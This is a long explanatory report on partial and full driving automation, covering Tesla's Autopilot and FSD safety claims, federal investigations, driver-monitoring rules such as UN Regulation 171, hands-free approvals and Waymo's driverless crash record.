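*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared crashes of cars that had partial automation with crashes of cars that had only safety features, such as emergency braking or lane departure prevention. The cars were Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017. The BMWs with partial automation did not crash significantly less than those with lane departure prevention alone.

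The Nissans with partial automation crashed less on motorways and similar roads, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would seldom switch the system on. Something other than the system therefore probably explains at least part of the difference, perhaps the kind of person who buys the better-equipped version.

This check on slow roads improved on earlier work. The HLDI, a sister institute that studies insurance losses, had reported early signs that Nissan's system was preventing crashes. A further report in 2021 used only insurance claims, which, according to Automotive Dive, could not be used to separate motorway crashes from those on residential streets. Nissans with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and partial automation did not reduce these claims further.

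IIHS (2024) quotes its president, David Harkey, calling partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a little strong for a study of two manufacturers' older systems, since a lack of evidence for a benefit doesn't rule one out. But companies that sell these systems as safety equipment should have to prove the benefit. Convenience and safety features are easy to confuse, and NHTSA itself has listed adaptive cruise control as a safety feature. A carmaker can truthfully say that its cars with partial automation crash less, even if all of the benefit comes from emergency braking.

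### Tesla's case for Autopilot

Tesla began fitting its cars with a forward radar, a camera and ultrasonic sensors in October 2014. The cars already needed computer-controlled brakes because US law required stability control. Tesla added emergency braking through a software update in early 2015. Another update that October added Autosteer, which steers the car within its lane. Autopilot consists mainly of Autosteer and adaptive cruise control.

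Autopilot reused safety parts such as computer-controlled brakes, but Tesla could probably have built it even if regulators had never required stability control, because luxury cars had used such brakes for years.

Tesla presented Autopilot as a safety improvement from the start, saying in 2015 that the system relieved drivers of "the most tedious and potentially dangerous aspects of road travel". In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck crossing the road. Tesla replied that this was the first known death in just over 130 million Autopilot miles, compared with one death per 94 million miles for US driving overall.

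One death is far too few to establish a rate. By the usual statistical methods, it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016) that Autopilot, used correctly, was already safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press". He added that disabling it would make no more sense than disabling the aircraft autopilots Tesla named it after.

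Musk also expected regulators to want about 6 billion miles of evidence before they approved true self-driving. Tesla's customers were then supplying about 3 million miles a day, so reaching that total would have taken five and a half years at that rate. Their cars recorded how people drove and where the software went wrong, and Tesla used this data to improve it. The supervised product thus helped to fund its unsupervised successor and supplied both training data and evidence for regulators. If early release brings forward a much safer system, it could save many lives later. But Tesla still has to show that the supervised version is safe now, especially for other road users, who never agreed to take part.

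### The disputed 40%

The most influential evidence for Autopilot's safety came from the government. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of the Florida crash without seeking a recall. In its closing report, the agency stated that Teslas' crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles. Tesla cited the figure in its defence after another fatal crash in 2018.

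NHTSA had calculated the rates from crash and mileage data that Tesla supplied. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to obtain the data and published a reanalysis in February 2019, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The reanalysis found that most of the cars were missing some mileage data from around the time Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had in effect counted the missing miles as zero.

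An invented example shows how much this can matter:

1. A fleet drives 10 million miles before it gets Autosteer and has 8 crashes, a rate of 0.8 per million miles.
2. The records omit 4 million of those miles but include all 8 crashes. The calculated rate is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33.
3. After installation the fleet still crashes at a rate of 0.8, and the records are complete.
4. The crash rate appears to have fallen by 40%, although nothing has changed.

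Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records. Among these, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had thrown out most of the data.

The objection has some merit against the 59% figure, because cars with complete records may have differed from the rest and the number of crashes was fairly small. But it does not support the 40% figure, because including more cars does not help if their mileage is wrong. Both calculations also compared the periods before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not the driver had it switched on. NHTSA said in 2018 that it had not assessed how effective the system was. The data do not support a claim of either a large benefit or a large harm.

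### Full Self-Driving and Tesla's current claims

In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the future software as an option. Selected customers got a test version for city streets in October 2020. Tesla now calls the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, it is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention.

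FSD also moved away from the usual set of driver-assistance parts. Starting in mid-2021, Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone.

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it, and one per roughly 702,000 miles for US drivers overall. In late 2025 it began claiming that cars using FSD had about seven times fewer major collisions than the national average.

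The main objection is that these figures compare different roads and drivers. Suppose every car, with or without Autopilot, has 0.2 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 per million in cities. If 95% of the miles driven on Autopilot are on motorways, its average is 0.29. If the other cars do only 30% of their miles on motorways, their average is 1.46. Autopilot then looks five times safer even though it prevents no crashes. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and drivers' ages and found that most or all of the advantage disappeared.

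Teslas are also newer than the average American car and have emergency braking. A fairer test would compare similar Teslas and drivers on the same roads with the system on and off, but outsiders don't have the data to run it.

Even a perfect comparison would measure the driver and the software together. If the software steers toward a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash, Tesla's figures count the mile as safe. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform alone, as it must in a robotaxi.

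### Crashes and federal investigations

The count of crashes may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. The report covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

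In March 2026 the agency upgraded this investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) lists two other inquiries into Tesla's driving software, and NHTSA has since received a petition about the company's robotaxis.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles covered | Latest stage |
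|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | About 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD running red lights or driving on the wrong side | October 2025 | About 2.88 million | Open as of September 2026 |
| Tesla's late reporting of crashes | August 2025 | Not applicable | Open as of September 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate |

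Other reports describe individual deaths. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers a crash that killed a school board member. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the federal reports.

A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. In Texas, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal crash investigators found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Redaction makes it hard for outsiders to tell such cases from software failures, which could hurt Tesla too if its software is as good as the company claims.

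### From safety monitors to the Cybercab

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using ordinary Model Y cars. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but an employee in the front passenger seat watched the road and could stop the car. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without this safety monitor. By September the service had spread to five other cities in Texas and Florida.

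The Cybercab, which joined the service on 3 September 2026, has two seats and no mirrors, steering wheel or pedals, so no one inside can take over. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had determined that the car met federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Tesla did not need NHTSA's approval before launching the Cybercab. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe*, reports that Tesla considers the car exempt from the rules on manual controls. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla's certification depended on treating certain standards as inapplicable. The agency is also trying to relax some of those standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes the agency's proposal to drop the brake pedal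 requirement for highly automated cars.

A car that nobody drives doesn't need a brake pedal, so changing the rule is reasonable. But neither the audit nor the proposed rule measures how well the Cybercab drives. The billions of miles that Tesla's customers have supervised can't show that either, because a person in those cars could still step on the brake.

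## Driver monitoring and hands-free driving

A driver can brake to prevent a crash only if they notice the need to brake. Carmakers therefore sell partial automation with a driver monitor, a set of sensors and warnings that checks whether the driver is paying attention. This safety feature is also the main reason that regulators and some carmakers now let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

### How a car judges attention

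The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands nearly always twist the wheel a little, so the car registers the driver's hands as off the wheel if the sensor measures no torque for several seconds. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may therefore get a warning despite watching closely. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) reports that in some cars a driver can avoid the warnings by attaching a weight to the wheel. Touch sensors in the rim can detect a light grip, but like torque sensors, they don't show whether the driver is watching the road.

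Newer cars add a camera and light the driver's face with infrared, which is invisible to people and works at night. Software estimates where the head is pointing from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. It then looks for the pupil and the reflection of the infrared lamp on the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves but the reflection barely does, so the distance between them gives the direction of gaze. If dark glasses or strong sunlight hide the eyes, the software can use head direction alone, which is less accurate because people can look down at a phone without moving their heads much.

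The same camera can look for drowsiness by measuring how long the eyelids stay down:

share of time closed = seconds with the eyes at least 80% closed ÷ seconds observed

Nine such seconds in a minute give 15%, far more than ordinary blinking.

None of these sensors measures attention itself, so a driver who faces the road while thinking about work passes every test. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule for level 2 systems, acknowledges in its introduction that monitors cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind has wandered.

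### From the first warning to a stop

Regulation 171 applies in the EU and in some other countries, but not in the United States. In its original form it requires a car to monitor both hands and gaze whenever a level 2 system is steering. If the driver looks away at more than 10 km/h, the car must respond by these deadlines:

1. After 5 seconds, it tells the driver to look at the road.
2. After 3 more seconds, it repeats the warning more strongly, with a sound or a vibration.
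3. Within another 5 seconds, it tells the driver to take control.
4. No later than 10 seconds after step 2, it starts bringing itself to a stop.

The whole sequence can take 18 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 600 metres. If a driver lets this happen more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the trip.

This is much stricter than the older steering rule, which allowed a car to travel for a minute, or two kilometres at that speed, with nobody holding the wheel. A separate EU rule on distraction warnings applies when people drive without assistance.

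| | Older UN steering rule | UN Regulation 171, original version | EU distraction warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car checks | Hands | Hands and gaze | Gaze, mainly downward |
| First warning | After 15 seconds | After 5 seconds (10 for hands if the eyes are on the road) | After 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, 6 seconds from 20 km/h |
| If the driver ignores it | Alarm at 30 seconds, system off at about 60 | Car stops itself | Warning may intensify |

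Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group, wanted a limit of two seconds, or at most 3.5, on glances away from the road. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But a two-second limit would also produce many more warnings about harmless glances, and drivers may learn to ignore constant warnings. Still, a five-second limit is lenient on city streets.

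### A warning in every new European car

The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. According to *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026), driver monitoring has become a standard safety technology in one of the world's largest car markets.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the car to warn a driver who looks for too long at an area that starts 30 degrees below eye level, such as the lap or the footwell. It does not have to react to a phone mounted high on the dashboard. Mütze calls systems that meet only this minimum "virtually useless". Officials may run their spot checks with a test driver who has no glasses, hat or beard, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

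In *All new cars in the EU now require a camera*, Poultney (2026) treats the requirement as a threat to privacy. The Commission anticipated part of this objection. Its rule forbids the system from identifying the driver and lets it keep only the data it needs to work. The driver can also switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

The warning may switch off while a level 2 system with its own monitor is steering. As a result, a driver who looks down at motorway speed gets a warning after 3.5 seconds when driving manually, but perhaps only after 5 seconds when the car is steering. The longer limit makes some sense because the assisted car stays in its lane during the glance, but assistance also makes long glances more tempting.

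### Permission to let go of the wheel

General Motors instead used the camera to let drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. Its Super Cruise system, launched on a Cadillac in 2017, steers on mapped motorways while a camera on the steering column checks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away too long, the car warns them with lights, then with sounds or vibrations, and finally slows to a stop.

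GM did not need a federal permit for this, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles. The company set the condition itself, presumably because it did not want to sell a hands-free car to people who would stop watching the road. Drivers would probably have taken their hands off the wheel anyway. Tesla's Autopilot relied for years on steering torque to detect drivers' hands, and many users let go between warnings. The camera mainly allowed GM to advertise hands-free driving openly, and it made hands-free driving safer than it was without a camera.

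In Europe, hands-free driving needed a regulator's consent. A presentation by Bocharov (2021) lists "hands-off" systems among the car industry's requests to UN rule-makers. The original text of Regulation 171 still required hands on the wheel, but it reserved empty paragraphs for hands-off requirements. The first set of amendments, in force since September 2025, allowed cars to omit the request to hold the wheel.

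A second set of rules, which UN delegates adopted in June 2026, goes further. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that a car may now overtake without asking the driver first, as long as the driver is looking ahead. The driver must keep hands on the wheel while the car overtakes, except on motorways. In exchange, carmakers must provide better monitoring and report serious incidents to the authorities, according to *UN R171* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

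The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* record some unease about this trade. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The task force's chair replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but thought the new freedoms might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The link between the safeguard and the riskier use it permits is unusually explicit here, since both are in the same document.

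### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for hands-free use in the Netherlands. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval relied on Regulation 171 and exemptions under Article 39, a provision of EU law for new technology that existing rules do not cover. Ford had already used Article 39 for hands-free motorway driving.

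Sensors in Tesla's system check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take over. RDW wrote that this "continuous strict monitoring" made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* claimed only that the system was "at least as safe" as others.

RDW had compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it, run more than 1,000 tests of its own and checked Tesla's statistics. It also reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about frequent failures, but the distance is too short to measure the risk of death. Even at the US rate of one death per 94 million miles (about 151 million kilometres), one would expect only 0.16 deaths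 over that distance. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which should help to find problems sooner.

The other EU countries may soon have to decide whether to admit the system. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the European Commission moved the meeting on the system to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote may take place there. In April, ETSC objected that one country's approval could lead a committee, meeting in private, to open city streets and rural roads to hands-off driving.

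### Do monitored drivers keep watching?

RDW's argument depends on whether monitoring works. A simple model shows how much can depend on it:

crashes per hour = system errors per hour × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and drivers miss 10% of the errors, resulting in one crash per 10,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system until it errs only once in 5,000 hours, but drivers come to trust it and miss half of the errors. The crash rate stays the same. If driver monitoring kept the share of missed errors at 10%, the improved system would crash only once in 50,000 hours. Regulation 171 acknowledges this risk, stating that the better a system is, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it.

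Field studies suggest that the share does rise. Mütze summarizes one by Dunn and colleagues (2021), in which drivers with experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually.

Reagan and colleagues at IIHS filmed 20 volunteers driving borrowed cars for four weeks. Ten drove a Volvo with lane centring. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or letting go of the wheel. The group was small, but the kind of person who volunteers can't easily explain the change, because the study compared each driver's later behaviour with their own early weeks.

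In a 2024 IIHS study of attention warnings, fourteen people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the torque sensor to detect.

Between the first and last weeks, the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. But around the time of the warnings, the drivers became more likely to look away, do something else or keep both hands off the wheel. They seem to have quickly learned how long they could ignore the road and how to keep the warnings from escalating. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show whether drivers would have been even less attentive without them.

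Drivers have to do more to pass a camera's check than a torque sensor's, because they at least have to look up. But looking up can also become a habit that requires little thought. Regulation 171 allows a car to count a driver as visually engaged again after as little as 0.2 seconds, though carmakers must also have a way to deal with repeated short glances away. A camera also doesn't necessarily correct what drivers believe about the car. In an IIHS survey from 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people with Nissan's system. Hands-free driving may encourage drivers to believe that their cars can drive themselves.

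### Tesla's 2023 recall and what followed

Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen driver monitoring, the largest such effort for cars on the road. The recall followed a federal investigation of crashes involving Autopilot. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.

The remedy was a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still use Autosteer on roads it wasn't designed for.

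In April 2024 NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's tests had raised concerns. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional, and drivers could easily reverse it.

Tesla then relaxed the checks on drivers' hands, and later their eyes, in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. Updates in 2024 let drivers keep their hands off the wheel without regular reminders, as long as the cabin camera showed that they were watching the road. In December 2025 Elon Musk said that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, though texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state.

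In September 2026 a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The films are evidence that people can fall asleep in these cars, which a monitor should catch early, but they don't show how often this happens or how many other sleepy drivers the warnings woke. RDW says Tesla's European software differs from the American version, so neither the films nor the Dutch record can settle whether the monitoring works in the other market.

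### Eyes off the road

DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a hands-free system that will change lanes, overtake and take exits at up to 85 mph from spring 2027. It is still level 2, so the driver has to watch the road. Mercedes will offer a similar system for city streets but require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

At level 3, the car watches the road, and the monitor only has to establish that the driver could take over. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for level 3 systems on motorways, requires the driver to be in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must also have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, in the last 30 seconds, regardless of where the driver is looking.

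| What the driver is doing | Level 2 monitor | Level 3 monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Accepts | Accepts |
| Facing the road, thinking of something else | Accepts | Accepts |
| Watching a film on the car's screen | Warns | Accepts |
| Sleeping | Warns | Warns |

The same camera can do both jobs, and the level 3 job is in one way easier, since open eyes are simpler to detect than attention. But even an awake driver who has been watching a film needs time to work out what the traffic is doing, the problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. Level 3 rules therefore give the driver a fixed period to respond to a request to take over, which British law calls a "transition demand". According to UK Parliament, the person in the driver's seat is not responsible for how the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*,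 from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns against underestimating what the rules require of the people who must supervise such systems.

General Motors plans to sell an eyes-off system from 2028, first on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that the system builds on Super Cruise but adds lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and backup steering, braking and power. These additions suggest that a better driver monitor could have contributed little to the step from hands-free to eyes-off driving. Once nobody has to watch the road, the car needs to keep driving safely after a fault for at least as long as a person takes to respond.

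Sterling Anderson, GM's product chief and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot programme, rejects the level 3 label. He distinguishes between cars that need a human ready to take over and cars that don't, and says GM will skip the first kind. But reports from 2025 described a system that would still need a person for exits and complicated city streets. If that remains true in 2028, the car will have to check that its driver is awake before the exit, or be able to park safely on its own. GM's longer-term plan, which Anderson calls "Mission Mode", is for cars to run errands with nobody inside.

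## Waymo: self-driving without a driver-assistance stage

Google tested a hands-free freeway system several years before General Motors sold one, but gave it up because drivers stopped watching the road. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Waymo never sold a driver-assistance product, yet by November 2026 its cars were carrying passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas with nobody driving. Its history is therefore a good test of the common view that driver assistance is a necessary step toward self-driving cars.

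### What the cameras recorded

In the autumn of 2012 Google asked employees from outside the project to use its Lexus test cars on their commutes. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers drove to the freeway, merged manually and switched the system on once they had settled into a lane. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were filming them. Dave (2017) reports in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that the team called the product "AutoPilot" and hoped to get it to market quickly.

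The volunteers loved the system, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But the videos showed people texting and putting on make-up, and one man searched the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone while travelling at 65 mph. The trial ended after a few weeks because a driver fell asleep at 90 km/h, according to Waymo (2019), a speech by John Krafcik, then the company's chief executive. Arkansas Online (2017) reports that two former engineers described more extreme incidents, including an employee climbing out of a window, but that Waymo disputed their account.

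All of this evidence is anecdotal. The company's accounts don't include how often drivers looked away, and they differ on whether dozens of employees took part or a hundred. Google also had a commercial reason to criticize its rivals' approach by the time it told the story. Still, the IIHS studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers later found a similar decline in attention, so the basic observation is probably right.

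Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged but was discouraged by how long they need to take over. Waymo cites a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and regain control. At 65 mph, a car travels about 0.3 miles in that time. Krafcik said the team decided to "take the human completely out of the loop". The team also wanted to serve people who can't drive, which no driver-assistance product could do.

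The cameras were a safety measure, similar to the driver monitors that carmakers later sold. GM used its camera to keep drivers attentive, but Google's engineers watched the footage and concluded that they couldn't rely on drivers at all. The safeguard led to more autonomy by showing that supervision was failing, which doesn't fit reuse, substitution or permission very well. Google may have given up on supervision too soon. It relied on promises, a little training and the threat of taking the car away, and a monitor that warns a distracted driver within seconds might have worked better.

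### Jumping and flying

Chris Urmson, who led the project, made the general case against gradual improvement in a March 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. He compared this approach to practising jumping in the hope of one day being able to fly. He began with an argument from the trial, "The better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get," and followed it with two technical ones.

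One concerned how often the system has to be right. An assistance system matters only when the driver makes a mistake that would cause a crash, which Urmson put at about once in 100,000 miles. A self-driving car makes a decision about ten times a second, or 1,000 times a mile:

100,000 miles × 1,000 decisions per mile = 100 million decisions

This exaggerates the gap, since most of those decisions are easy and the car can correct a poor one a tenth of a second later. But a system that handles only half of the dangerous situations is useless as a replacement for the driver, even though an emergency brake that prevents half of a driver's crashes is a great success.

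The other argument concerned uncertainty. If an assistance system braked every time a pedestrian might step into the road, it would infuriate drivers, so it has to wait until the pedestrian is almost certain to do so. A self-driving car can slow down early and reassess. Software tuned for driver assistance may therefore be a poor starting point for self-driving, though the argument doesn't apply to the brakes themselves.

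### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo's technology came largely from the contests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held for driverless vehicles (Becker, 2020, *A Brief History of Automated Driving*). Google started its project in January 2009 with about 15 engineers. Some had worked on Stanford's race car, and Urmson came from Carnegie Mellon University, whose car won the 2007 race through mock city traffic.

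Five of the six cars that finished that race carried a new lidar with 64 laser beams, and Google put the same sensor on its first test cars. Lidar times how long a pulse of light takes to come back:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. The car lines up its sensor data with a stored map to find its position, then adds the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians it detects and predicts where each will go.

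Relying on detailed maps limits where the car can drive. That would be a serious flaw in a car for private buyers, since, as Becker points out, few people would want one that works only in suburban Silicon Valley. A car sold to the public has to work nearly everywhere, and it needs a driver until the software can manage that. A taxi service can decline trips outside its area, so the business model helped Waymo skip driver assistance.

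Waymo still relied on human supervision during development. It kept trained test drivers behind the wheel for years, began small-scale testing without them in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Professional drivers can get bored too, and in June 2018 a Waymo test driver reportedly dozed off on a freeway and inadvertently switched off the system, and the car hit the median, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*.

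When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can still request information from a remote worker. Waymo credits this arrangement with helping it expand safely. Before releasing a new version of its system, the company also relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To make this argument, Waymo lists possible hazards, sets a standard for each and checks the evidence against it.

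### Fewer crashes than human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash counts with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions, and the intervals are based on the usual assumption that crashes occur independently at a steady rate.

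| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police records and local mileage, weighted toward the districts where it drives most. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers. Because people don't report every crash, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

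The benefit varies by crash type. Injury crashes at intersections are down 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%, presumably because a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, also suggests large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

It is too early to say much about deaths alone. At one death per 94 million miles, the national rate that Tesla quoted in 2016, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record of zero would be barely distinguishable from chance.

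The most useful outside check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but its figure counts only injuries and covers a longer period.

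IIHS also criticized the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not how many miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Some safety advocates also call Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins (2026).

Another possible objection is that the average human driver is a weak benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that addresses the point about old cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries than people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, and 88% and 92% fewer than all drivers. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo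 is harder to compare with sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Waymo also considers whether cheap, easy rides could add enough traffic to cancel the safety gain. It argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%, which understates its case. If a Waymo mile has 18% of the usual risk of an injury crash, the company's cars could drive about 5.6 miles (1 ÷ 0.18) for each human-driven mile they replace before injuries increased. The margin is smaller if passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus, which are safer than cars.

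### Closed freeways and stopped school buses

Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a reliable result. Some of its worst problems in 2026 occurred on freeways. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

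On 11 November California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in every market, its second halt in California that year.

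Later that month the company issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries, but it was still working on a remedy.

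NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier recall worked. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update.

In his 2015 talk, Urmson named construction zones, school buses and police hand signals as things a self-driving car must understand. Eleven years later, Waymo was recalling cars over all three. People also drive into construction zones and pass school buses, so these failures don't negate the crash record. But crash statistics can miss a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and a software error can affect every car in the fleet at once.

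### Components and product stages

Waymo did not offer a driver-assistance product, but it still used driver-assistance parts. It fitted its system to ordinary cars from Lexus, Chrysler and Jaguar. Modern production cars come with stability control, so a computer can already apply their brakes.

Google designed its own small car but still bought parts from the car industry. The Auto Channel's *2015 Automotive News World Congress* (2015) lists long-range radar from Bosch and steering gear from ZF Lenksysteme among those parts. Autocar Pro's *Google partners with auto suppliers on self-driving car* reports that Continental, another big supplier of brakes and driver assistance, had begun talks with Google in 2012.

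Even the race cars depended on such parts. Stanford's 2007 entry, Junior, was a Volkswagen Passat with an electronic brake booster and a steering motor that a computer could control. Its builders saw more continuity between driver assistance and self-driving than Urmson later did. In The Auto Channel (2007), Sebastian Thrun of Stanford, who later led Google's project, described a self-driving car as the result of pushing driver assistance "to its limit". He also expected technology from Junior to be used in ordinary safety systems.

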